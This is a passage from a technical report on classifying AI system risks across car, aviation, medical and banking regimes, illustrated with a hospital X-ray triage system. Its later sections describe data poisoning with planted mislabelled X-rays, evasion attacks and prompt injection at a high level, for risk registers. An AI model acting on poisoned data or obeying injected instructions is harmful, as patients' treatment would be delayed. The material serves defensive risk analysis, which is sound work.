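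The ISO/IEC report also sorts the technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards fit it. Class I can meet the standards as they are. Class II cannot fully meet them, but other methods can fill the gap. For Class III, nobody has identified methods that would. The report explains the difference by how much scientific knowledge a model is based on. When engineers know how the inputs relate to the output, the model can be transparent and complete enough for them to demonstrate that it meets the safety requirements. This is hard to demonstrate when the phenomenon is too complex for engineers to know that relationship. No equation defines what a person looks like, so the camera system belongs in Class II at best.

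Combining the two classifications gives a relative level of risk and suggests what to do about it. If the camera system were Class III, the sensible design would keep the light curtain and use the camera only to slow the arm earlier.

ISO/IEC also warn against systems that keep improving themselves, because their behaviour becomes less and less like the behaviour testers checked. Extra data can make a function worse at the cases that matter most, since common observations outweigh rare ones. A camera system that retrained on thousands of ordinary work shifts might get worse at recognising a worker lying on the floor.

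The report's risk factors are nearly the same as the sources in ISO/IEC 23894, with resilience to malicious inputs as the main addition. Its definitions are more useful than its risk factors to someone who has to combine risk registers. It gives both the ISO 31000 and the product-safety definitions of risk, and labels the first organisational and the second functional safety. The report defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so its scope would not include the camera system secretly recording how often each worker went to the toilet.

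The document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. The same committee has been developing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements for an assessor to check, but following it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

### Aircraft: domains and assurance at two levels

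Aviation regulators have long used two levels, systems and items, where an item is an individual piece of hardware or software. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) adds a level between them called the "AI/ML constituent". It groups the item containing the model with the ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In a camera system that guides a landing, the constituent might include the code that crops the image, the model that finds the runway, and the code that converts the result into a position. The display and the autopilot are outside it.

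This grouping would have helped the hospital because it would have put the image-preparation code and the model inside one boundary, under one set of requirements.

EASA also describes the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain applies to the whole system and covers conditions such as weather and geography. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the constituent and refines those conditions in the detail needed to collect data. "Daylight landings in good visibility" might be enough for the pilot's manual, but the people who collect training images need to know the angle of the sun, the wear on the runway markings and how many pixels wide the runway is at each distance. EASA also expects applicants to record where one condition depends on another. For example, snow on the runway and an air temperature of 30°C are each plausible, but the team needs no images of both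 together.

Once applicants write down the ODD, they must show that they have covered it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies two EASA objectives that concern this coverage, DM-08 on data and LM-16 on the learned model. EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into small boxes and checking the amount of data and the model's stability in each. Three conditions with five bands each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 boxes, which a team can fill. Ten such conditions give 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, and a hundred images per box would require nearly a billion images. Dependencies between conditions remove some boxes, but rarely enough. The paper therefore treats proving completeness as a serious engineering problem in its own right.

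EASA calls the rest of the work on the constituent learning assurance. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Learning assurance replaces the tracing with planned steps to find and correct errors in the data and the training, until the team has adequate confidence that the constituent performs as required, works on new data and is robust. EASA draws the process as a W because the team verifies the model twice, once after training and again after installing it on the hardware that will fly. A model can pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, engineers compressed it to fit the aircraft's computer.

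The usual safety assessment still applies at system level. It assigns each item a letter according to how bad a failure could be, from A for catastrophic and B for hazardous to D for minor. EASA will at first refuse supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in constituents with items at level A or B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at level D. Aircraft designers can often lower an item's level by adding an independent backup, but EASA does not allow this for items within an AI/ML constituent until it has more experience. If an undetected error in the landing system could lead to a crash, and the model is therefore at level A, the applicant has to redesign the system so that the aircraft's safety depends less heavily on the model.

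The concept paper also has separate guidance for the risk that remains because nobody can fully open the "AI black box". Once the system is in service, the operator compares its performance with set thresholds and updates the original safety assessment with real data to see whether the safety margin is shrinking.

Another classification sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them, and Level 3 systems act with remote supervision or none. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, holds that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It objects to rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, a position that would rule out much of Level 2.

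EASA's guidance is not yet law. It describes objectives and possible ways to meet them, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the guidance leaves the choice of tools and processes open. However, an aircraft cannot fly commercially without approval, and the safety and security assessments are already mandatory. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first AI rules, NPA 2025-07, to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each area of aviation.

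The proposal is cautious, like the concept paper. EASA told Halldale that it limits criticality at first and does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. But developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on 12 August.

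### Medical devices: an order for the safeguards

The third edition of ISO 14971 (2019) uses the same chain as the draft prEN 18228, from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. It also separates the probability of exposure from the probability of injury, as in the earlier calculation for the ageing detector.

The classification of safeguards probably affects manufacturers more than the classification of hazards does. ISO 14971 ranks safeguards in a fixed order of priority, with safer design first, protective measures in the device or its manufacture second, and information for users, such as warnings and training, last. Suppose the X-ray system is right so often that radiologists leave the routine queue until the afternoon. A safer design would move every image up the queue as it waits. A protective measure would sound an alarm when an image has waited an hour. A paragraph in the manual telling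 radiologists not to rely on the ranking would be acceptable by itself only if the other two were impracticable. The manufacturer also has to verify that the chosen safeguard works and check that it creates no new risk, such as an alarm that sounds so often that staff learn to ignore alarms.

That example is a case of overtrust, one of the headings in AAMI 34971 (2023), which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The other headings are data management, bias, data storage with security and privacy, and adaptive systems. AAMI, the US association for medical instruments, published the guidance with BSI. It supplies questions and example hazards that a team used to working on infusion pumps might not think of, but adds no steps to ISO 14971. ISO has been turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2.

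The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on changes to models. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining. Under a 2022 law, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Its final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024 and again in August 2025, describes three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A plan helps only with changes that were foreseen. The developer of the X-ray system could have obtained advance approval for adding new makes of machine, with a minimum share of collapsed lungs that each retrained version must detect. When the hospital announced its purchase, the developer could then have retrained, tested and released the update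 without another application.

A separate FDA draft from January 2025 covers the whole life cycle of AI devices. It extends the risk assessment to information that is missing or unclear to users, so a confusing display of the urgency score would need its own entry.

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they need the agency's authorisation to sell most devices of this kind. The US quality regulation in force since February 2026 also incorporates ISO 13485, which requires risk management. ISO 14971 has more formal weight in the EU, where its European version is a harmonised standard under the Medical Device Regulation.

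### Banks: wrong models and wrong uses

Bank supervisors need different categories because credit models don't cause physical injury and seldom stop working outright. SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance, listed two main causes of model risk. A model might contain fundamental errors and produce inaccurate outputs, or people might use a sound model incorrectly or for the wrong purpose.

For example, a bank builds a model from the records of salaried borrowers, and it predicts their mortgage defaults well. Another department then uses the model to approve loans to self-employed people, whose income goes up and down. Developers will find no mistake in the model, because the mistake was the decision to use it for these loans. The department that made that decision has to correct it.

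The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps the idea that an accurate model can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused", but now mainly distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from complexity, assumptions, input quality and data limits. Materiality combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model, with purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement usually matters more. A crude model that nobody relies on may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check.

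To validate an important model, reviewers examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it still performs as customers and markets change. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means reviewers need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get changes made. Before the second department uses the mortgage model, sound practice would be to analyse the new use and check whether the existing controls are adequate for it.

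The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess risk across all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Suppose five models each have a 2% chance of a serious error this year. If the errors were independent, the chance of all five at once would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same house price index and the whole 2% comes from faults in that index, the chance is 2%, but a register that rates each model separately will not show this.

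The US guidance has little legal force. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which it excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

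Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, takes a broader approach in Guideline E-23, which counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline traces model risk to flaws or limits in a model's design, development, implementation or use. Its examples include wrong assumptions, poor data, unintended use, and inadequate monitoring or controls. Including inadequate monitoring or controls is unusual because it treats a weak safeguard as a source of risk in its own right. The guideline is not a statute either, but OSFI's supervisors assess institutions against it.

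### Distinctions that recur

| Regime | Main classes | Example entry | What the firm does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Random or systematic failure | Short circuit starts the brakes | Calculates a rate, or uses stricter methods of design and test | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiency and triggering condition | Bridge shadow in low sun | Changes or restricts the function; searches for unknown cases | Voluntary |
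| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Output insufficiency, systematic error, random hardware error | Too few partly hidden pedestrians in the data | Sets and checks safety requirements for data | Voluntary and provisional |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Class of technology and type of use | Learned camera system that stops a robot | Chooses a design to suit the combination | Information only |
| EASA concept paper (2024) | Constituent or system; criticality; authority | Worn runway markings missing from the images | Shows coverage of the ODD and applies learning assurance | Guidance; rules proposed |
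| ISO 14971 (2019), AAMI 34971 (2023) | Hazard, hazardous situation, harm; three ranks of control | Radiologists trust the ranking too much | Tries design before protection, and protection before warnings | Harmonised in the EU; guidance for the AI part |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Inherent risk and materiality; misuse | Salaried-borrower model used for the self-employed | Validates the model and reviews each new use | Not enforceable |
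| OSFI E-23 (from May 2027) | Flaws in design, development, implementation or use | Nobody monitors a credit model | Rates each model and manages it to match | Supervisory expectation |

Most of these regimes distinguish failures where a system departs from its design from failures where the design is inadequate for the conditions. Car engineers have a separate standard for each, and EASA approaches the distinction through the operational design domain (ODD). The distinction is worth a column in any risk register because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. Installing an identical spare fixes the first kind but not the second. For example, a second copy of the X-ray model would have missed the same collapsed lungs.

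A second recurring distinction is between problems with the model and problems with its use. The mortgage model and the overtrusted X-ray ranking could both pass every technical test, and foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448 is similar. But the sectors assign responsibility differently. A bank usually controls both the model and the department that uses it, so it can forbid the new use. A device manufacturer cannot give orders to radiologists, which is one reason ISO 14971 puts design ahead of instructions.

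The regimes differ more in how they classify missing safeguards. Most treat a safeguard as a response to a risk, and its absence appears only when someone reviews that risk. But OSFI includes inadequate controls among the causes, and the European Defence Agency's annex on AI risks lists "System does not get validated" as a separate entry.

A rating from one sector does not apply in another. Level C for a car is assigned on the assumption that the fault occurs, EASA's letters depend on the worst effect of a failure, and a bank's "high" may mostly reflect the size of a loan portfolio. A supplier that sells the same image model to a car maker and a hospital can reuse the description of a weakness and the test that revealed it, but should rate the weakness again for each customer.

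### General-purpose models

These classifications depend on the system having a stated task. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can both summarise a contract and suggest a drug dose. Its developer cannot divide all possible text into categories and count the examples in each, so the ODD has no obvious dimensions. It is also unclear what counts as a departure from the design. ISO/IEC list the lack of an advance specification among the problems of verifying any AI system, and this problem is worst for a model not built for a particular task.

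The banks' distinction between error and misuse is also hard to apply when a model has no single intended purpose. If a hospital uses a chatbot to rank X-ray reports and it misses an urgent one, the developer can call this misuse and the hospital can call it an error, and neither is clearly wrong. Updates are another difficulty, because EASA's concept paper covers only models that stay frozen after approval, whereas a company that offers a model over the internet may replace it while a customer is still testing it.

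Regulators have not settled how to classify generative AI models. US bank agencies left generative AI out. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, puts large language models under hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with logic and stored knowledge, though most machine-learning researchers would call them deep learning. EASA's second concept paper covers only data-driven learning, so the label affects whether it covers large language models.

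A hospital can still use much of the structure of these classifications if it classifies the application rather than the model. For example, an application that drafts discharge letters in German for adult surgical patients, with a doctor signing each one, has a domain, possible triggering conditions and a recognisable misuse. The hospital can collect test cases for this application, but it still cannot see the model's training data or prevent an update unless its contract allows it to.

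Shared dependence matters more in this setting. If a hospital's triage, letter-writing and coding tools all run on the same language model, one bad update can affect all three, just as one faulty house price index affects five credit models.

The distinction between checked and unchecked outputs also transfers well. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Applying this test doesn't require a list of every input the model might receive. It does require establishing whether the doctor who signs the letters really checks them, because signing after five seconds of reading is not an independent check.

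## Contributors in the components and the operating conditions

A team has to decide what a system includes before it can list what might go wrong inside it. The hospital's X-ray system consists of four technical parts and a person who uses the result. All the figures for it below are invented.

The X-ray scanner records the image. Formatting code crops the image to a square, shrinks it and adjusts the grey values. The classifier, the trained model, scores the image between 0 and 1 for signs of a collapsed lung. The worklist, from which radiologists take their next image, puts images that score above 0.5 in an urgent queue and the rest in a routine one. A radiologist reads urgent images within an hour and routine ones by the end of the day.

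| Part | Who supplies it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Equipment maker; the hospital maintains it | Raw image |
| Image formatting | AI developer | Small square image |
| Classifier | AI developer | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Worklist | Records software company | Place in a queue |
| Radiologist | Hospital | Diagnosis |

The boundary runs from the scanner's detector to the patient's place in the worklist. The radiologist is outside it because they are a user who may catch a mistake. The developer might prefer a boundary around the formatting code and the classifier, which together roughly match what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent. The narrower boundary works for the developer's own tests, but the register needs the wider one because a patient waits as long whichever company's part failed. Faults in the connections between the parts require a separate search.

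The hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 1,000 of them show a collapsed lung. Of those, 800 are follow-ups of patients who already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The other 200 show untreated patients, and the hospital bought the system to find them. The intended domain is front-view X-rays of adults from two named makes of scanner, with the patient either standing in the X-ray department or lying in bed on a ward.

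### What has to hold, and against which changes

For "robustness of what", the hospital wants at least 95% of untreated collapsed lungs to reach the urgent queue, so that it misses at most 10 of the 200 each year. It also wants the urgent queue to hold at most 10% of all images, because radiologists could not meet the one-hour limit with a longer queue. Without this second condition, a classifier could catch 100% of the untreated collapsed lungs by marking every image urgent.

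Tamponi and colleagues name three drivers that determine which changes matter for robustness: the use case, the data and the model. The use case covers the task and its surroundings. Their healthcare examples include a patient's other illnesses and, for CT scans, the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. All of these apply to chest X-rays too. The data driver covers quantity, quality and type. For example, images can be noisy or blurred, and text can contain typing errors or substituted words. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network, can raise accuracy on ordinary images but makes some models easier to attack.

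Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that recognise disease in medical images. Both studies measured how well the model ranked diseased images above healthy ones, before and after a change. In the first, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, researchers attacked the model in six ways, each at three strengths. In the second, on tuberculosis in chest X-rays, they trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A hospital that copied the first test plan would learn nothing about how its classifier performs with a new scanner.

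The hospital had to choose the 95% figure itself because the AI Act sets no metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues complain that general standards also leave these to providers, which invites arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. They say the Commission's research centre wants a few general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which they consider hardly feasible. They propose that general standards set the principles and vocabulary, while domain-specific standards list the perturbations that matter in each field, with their causes and suggested mitigations. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of good practice to which providers could contribute. The Commission's formal request for standards already allows specifications for particular domains.

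General rules are easier to write and maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover products that sector committees have not anticipated. The case for domain-specific rules is strongest for thresholds, because the tolerable miss rate for collapsed lungs has no bearing on the tolerable rate for shoplifters. But the comparison by Tamponi and colleagues suggests that a standard for healthcare, or even for medical imaging, would be too broad, since it would cover both the kidney study and the tuberculosis study. The repository may therefore be the more useful part of the proposal, provided someone pays to maintain it.

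### Data: gaps, errors and drift

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, by Steimers and Schneider, points out that a model will be as faulty as its training data if the data contain errors or do not cover the full range of cases. However, gaps in the data show up differently from errors.

Suppose bedside X-rays, taken with the patient lying down, make up 2% of the developer's images but 25% of the hospital's. In that position, trapped air collects at the front of the chest, so a collapsed lung looks different. The classifier finds 97% of collapsed lungs in standing patients and 80% in patients lying down. The developer's test gives 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 80 = 96.7%, which meets the hospital's requirement, but the result at the hospital is 0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 80 = 92.8%, which is too low. The shortfall exists from the first day, but only someone who counts the two groups separately can see it.

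Wrong data are harder to notice. Suppose the developer labels old X-rays by searching the radiologists' reports for "pneumothorax", the medical name for a collapsed lung, and the search also counts reports that say "no pneumothorax". The classifier then learns from healthy lungs labeled as collapsed. If the test labels come from the same search, the classifier will score better by repeating the mistake. The developer will find the problem only when a radiologist rereads a sample of the images.

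Errors of this kind are common even in test sets that specialists build carefully. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simple tasks for language models. After four people had tried each task, 251 groups of questions remained. An audit then removed 115 of these groups for ambiguous wording, doubtful reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

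Drifting data differ from the other two because performance was good at first. The ageing detector is an example. Falling contrast in the monthly average image would reveal the ageing before anyone had confirmed a missed diagnosis. However, a change in the inputs does not prove that performance has fallen. In winter the hospital X-rays more people with pneumonia, which changes the average image, but the system may still detect collapsed lungs as well as before.

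### The model: sensitivity, spurious cues and calibration

A model is too sensitive if its output changes a lot when the input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a radiographer repeats an X-ray because the patient moved, and the second image is two degrees off the first. If the model's score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the patient drops from the urgent queue to the routine one. Comparing scores on pairs of nearly identical images clearly shows this weakness, which an average over thousands of different patients can hide.

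A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without having anything to do with the diagnosis. Chest drains are a good candidate, because 80% of the hospital's images of collapsed lungs show one. Suppose the classifier has partly learned to recognise drains. It finds 98% of the collapsed lungs with a drain and only 60% of those without:

- with a drain: 0.98 × 800 = 784 found
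- without a drain: 0.60 × 200 = 120 found

The system finds 904 of 1,000 patients overall, or 90.4%, but it misses 80 of the 200 without drains. Those are the patients the hospital bought it for, since doctors are already treating the ones with drains.

More images from the same hospital would not help, because the same proportion would show drains. Steimers and Schneider favour simple, interpretable models, partly because a developer can find and remove features that have no causal connection to the result, but they acknowledge that such models are often less accurate. The loss of accuracy may be large for images, so the developer will probably have to collect more X-rays of untreated patients instead.

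Calibration is how closely a model's scores match the actual frequencies. Of 100 images that score 0.9, about 90 should show a collapsed lung. Poor calibration matters in the hospital because the worklist applies a fixed threshold of 0.5. Suppose scores from one make of scanner all come out 0.15 too low. The classifier would still rank sick patients above healthy ones as well as before, so the measure used in the kidney and tuberculosis studies would not fall. But every patient whose score should have been between 0.5 and 0.65 would go into the routine queue.

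A model can also give an extreme score to an input unlike its training data. Steimers and Schneider explain that a score's distance from the decision boundary (here, 0.5) indicates reliability only where the training data are plentiful. Elsewhere, few or no examples determined where the boundary runs, so the distance means little. For instance, the model might give a score of 0.02 to an X-ray of a patient with one lung, even though the X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

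### Surrounding software and hardware

Defects in ordinary code are usually easier to diagnose and fix because the same input produces the same mistake and a programmer can correct the line responsible. For example, the formatting code might crop each image around its centre. In very tall patients, this cuts off the top of the lungs, where a small collapse often shows when the patient is standing. The classifier then reports no collapse, which is correct for the cropped image. The misses all occur in very tall patients, which suggests that retraining the model would be the wrong repair.

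A software update can also cause problems even if it has no defect. For example, if a new version of an image library shrinks images by a slightly different method, they all become a little smoother than those in the training data. All the scores may then shift on the same day, so the date of the update is the first thing to check.

Hardware can fail outright, or it can be too limited for the work. For example, if the hospital's computer needs 40 seconds per image and 30 patients arrive after a bus crash, the last patient waits 20 minutes for a score. Memory errors are less predictable because their effect depends on which digit changes. Many models store each learned number in 32 binary digits. If radiation flips the last digit of 0.5, the number becomes 0.50000006, a change too small to notice. If it flips the most significant digit of the exponent, the number becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸,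 and the scores will probably be nonsense.

Developers also reduce numerical precision deliberately. To fit a model onto a cheaper computer, they may store each learned number in 8 binary digits, which allows only 256 values. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and developers round each number to the nearest one. Most scores move only slightly, so the average accuracy may hardly change. The patients at risk are those whose scores were just above 0.5, who are likely to have faint signs that a tired radiologist might also miss.

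Rounding can make even a single computer give different answers to the same question. If a machine that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions repeatedly with random choice switched off. Between 0.2% and 4.9% of repeated answers still differed in correctness, which they attribute to the software and hardware that run the models.

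### Language models: wording and repetition

Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads referring doctors' notes and flags any that suggest a collapsed lung. One doctor writes "shortness of breath" and another writes "dyspnoea", which means the same thing. The choice of term should not affect whether the model flags a note.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a model that correctly diagnosed chronic lung disease in a 72-year-old smoker and gave its answer under the required headings. When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the diagnosis was still right but the headings were wrong, so software that looked for the required headings would have found nothing. When the prompt's sentence structure was changed, the model diagnosed fluid in the lungs instead. The example illustrates errors in format and diagnosis, but it does not show how common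 they are now, because the study's models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are several generations old.

Larger studies measure how often wording affects a model's results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in several wordings. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results. Average accuracy changes little because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, although 19 answers have changed.

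Some of the conflict may come from rewording that changed a question's meaning. Human annotators agreed with the check for matching meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the data set, so a few of the pairs probably did not match. The highest figures also come from the worst combinations of model and test. Even so, the remaining instability is too large to ignore in a hospital.

The group's later study of more than twenty models separates the effect of wording from that of chance. Four of the models answered questions in seven wordings, five times each, with some randomness switched on. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers disagreed more often across wordings than across repetitions of one wording. For Qwen-3 8B, a small model, the disagreement rate was 6.6% across repetitions and 17.2% across wordings. A developer who tests robustness by running one prompt many times will therefore overestimate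 it.

Faghih and colleagues also show why average performance is a poor basis for choosing a model. If a model answers a share *A* of a question's wordings correctly, its chance of succeeding on five random wordings in a row is *A*⁵, which is then averaged over all questions. Suppose two models both average 80%. The first answers 80% of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, so its chance of five successes is 80%. The second has *A* = 0.8 on every question, so its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. However, the second is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, while the first still has only an 80% chance.

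The second model is better for a programmer who can keep rephrasing a request until the code works. The hospital needs the first, because a doctor writes each note once. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half switched rank depending on whether one success in five was enough or all five had to succeed.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 newer models, 16 of which came out after late July 2026. Their 544 tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, come in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single try. The chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged 85.8%. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, 16 successes in a row would happen only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The observed rate is higher, so the failures must cluster on particular tasks, which a team can find and describe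 in a register. In this benchmark, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so these are not everyday error rates. Individual volunteers answered the main versions of the tasks correctly 90.8% of the time. No volunteer answered the same question four times, so the study does not show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

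The choice of instructions also affects stability. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that those performing better on average were also more stable when the style changed. A hospital that tries several instructions and keeps the most accurate will probably gain some stability too. It can't assume that a newer or larger model will bring the same gain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied substantially between models, and that larger models were often less consistent from run to run, though generally better calibrated. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital should reopen the entry on wording.

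### Natural perturbations and deliberate attacks

The changes described so far could all happen without anyone intending harm. Researchers call stability against such changes natural robustness, as opposed to adversarial robustness, which is stability against deliberate attacks. The distinction affects how a team estimates the probability of failure. Suppose one X-ray in a million contains a pattern of noise that makes the classifier overlook a collapsed lung. At 20,000 images a year, the hospital would expect to see one every 50 years, but an attacker who knows the pattern can produce it at any time.

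A team can therefore estimate the frequency of natural perturbations from records, but for attacks it has to ask who could gain and what access they have. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, makes the same division. In its example, a system that detects tracks, the team may argue that attacks are not relevant to the intended use. Experts in safety, AI and the field in question then have to approve the argument. The hospital would struggle to make that argument, because criminals extort money from hospitals and some of its images come from outside.

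NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the main public classification of attacks. It separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, and sorts attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goal and the life-cycle stage at which the attack takes place.

| Attacker's goal | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: keep others from getting timely, reliable service | Corrupted training data make the classifier useless | Inputs that take very long to process hold up the urgent queue |
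| Integrity: make the system give wrong outputs | Planted examples teach the classifier to overlook certain images | An altered image gives a sick patient a low score |
| Privacy: extract protected information | Outside the main focus | Somebody works out whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data |
| Misuse (generative AI only) | Not listed separately | A user gets round the restrictions on a language model |

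Attacks during training are called poisoning, and attacks that alter an input after release are called evasion. The stage matters for the register because it determines who can intervene. Only the developer can protect the training data, while the hospital controls who can reach the scanner and the network. The attack and the harm can also occur at different stages, since a poisoned classifier usually does its damage after release.

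The four attacker goals overlap for language models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with its intended use, appears under all of them. A risk register that sorts attacks by goal would therefore list it four times, although one safeguard might address several of the entries.

Privacy attacks belong in a security or data-protection register rather than a robustness register, because they do not make the system perform worse. If someone discovers whose X-rays a developer used to train a classifier, the breach is serious, but the classifier still ranks patients as well as before.

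Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and testers use this assumption to find the worst case. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit inputs and observe the results. A test report is hard to interpret if it doesn't state how much the attacker was assumed to know, because a model that resists an outsider may still fail against a former employee with inside knowledge.

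The taxonomy deliberately leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, as well as conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. It is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It also warns that most defences are based on experience and have no mathematical guarantee, so a defence that passed earlier tests may fail against a new kind of attack.

### Why the AI Act separates attacks

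Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the EU AI Act as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. The recitals suggest a practical reason for the separation. Recital 76, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes among its guiding questions for compliance, attributes attacks to "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". Other digital products face such attackers too, and the Cyber Resilience Act already covers their security. Under Recital 77, complying with that law can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements but not those for robustness or accuracy, since a secure product can still fail when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner.

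The separation is awkward for engineers because the same weakness can lead to both kinds of failure. For example, faint stripes that lower a classifier's score on an image could come from a worn cable or an intruder. Training the classifier on striped images might help in both cases, but the cable comes under paragraph 4 and the intruder under paragraph 5, with different evidence for each.

Paragraph 5 also has its own draft standard, prEN 18282, set out in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing standards for the Act. The draft takes its five headings from the list in paragraph 5 and describes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical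 documentation.

Using the draft with NIST's taxonomy requires translating some terms. NIST places data poisoning in the training stage, but the draft also counts tampering with documents that a model looks up while answering. The draft uses "confidentiality" for what NIST calls "privacy". None of the draft's five headings is specifically about attacks that make a system slow or unavailable, though its definition of a security incident includes them.

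A note in prEN 18282, the draft on cybersecurity, links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, but prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, leaves out risks to organisations. prEN 18282 sets up no risk management system of its own, so its results have to feed into the provider's general one. A provider that finds that its training data could be poisoned should therefore add the harm to a patient who is kept waiting, because the security analysis may cover only the damage to the company.

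The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecast publication for 12 January 2027. Like prEN 18228, it is not yet a harmonised standard.

### The first three entries

The table below shows three entries, each classified by the earliest cause that someone could have acted on. As in the earlier example of the ageing detector, one in five patients with a collapsed lung who are sent to the routine queue are harmed.

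| | C1: Chest drains | C2: Lower precision | C3: Planted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Training data contain too few untreated collapsed lungs | Developer compresses the classifier for a cheaper computer | Somebody adds mislabelled X-rays to the training data |
| Component | Data | Hardware and model | Data |
| Route to harm | Classifier relies on drains; untreated patients go to the routine queue | Scores just above 0.5 fall below it; faint cases go to the routine queue | Retrained classifier overlooks certain images; those patients go to the routine queue |
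| Harm | Delayed treatment | Delayed treatment | Delayed treatment |
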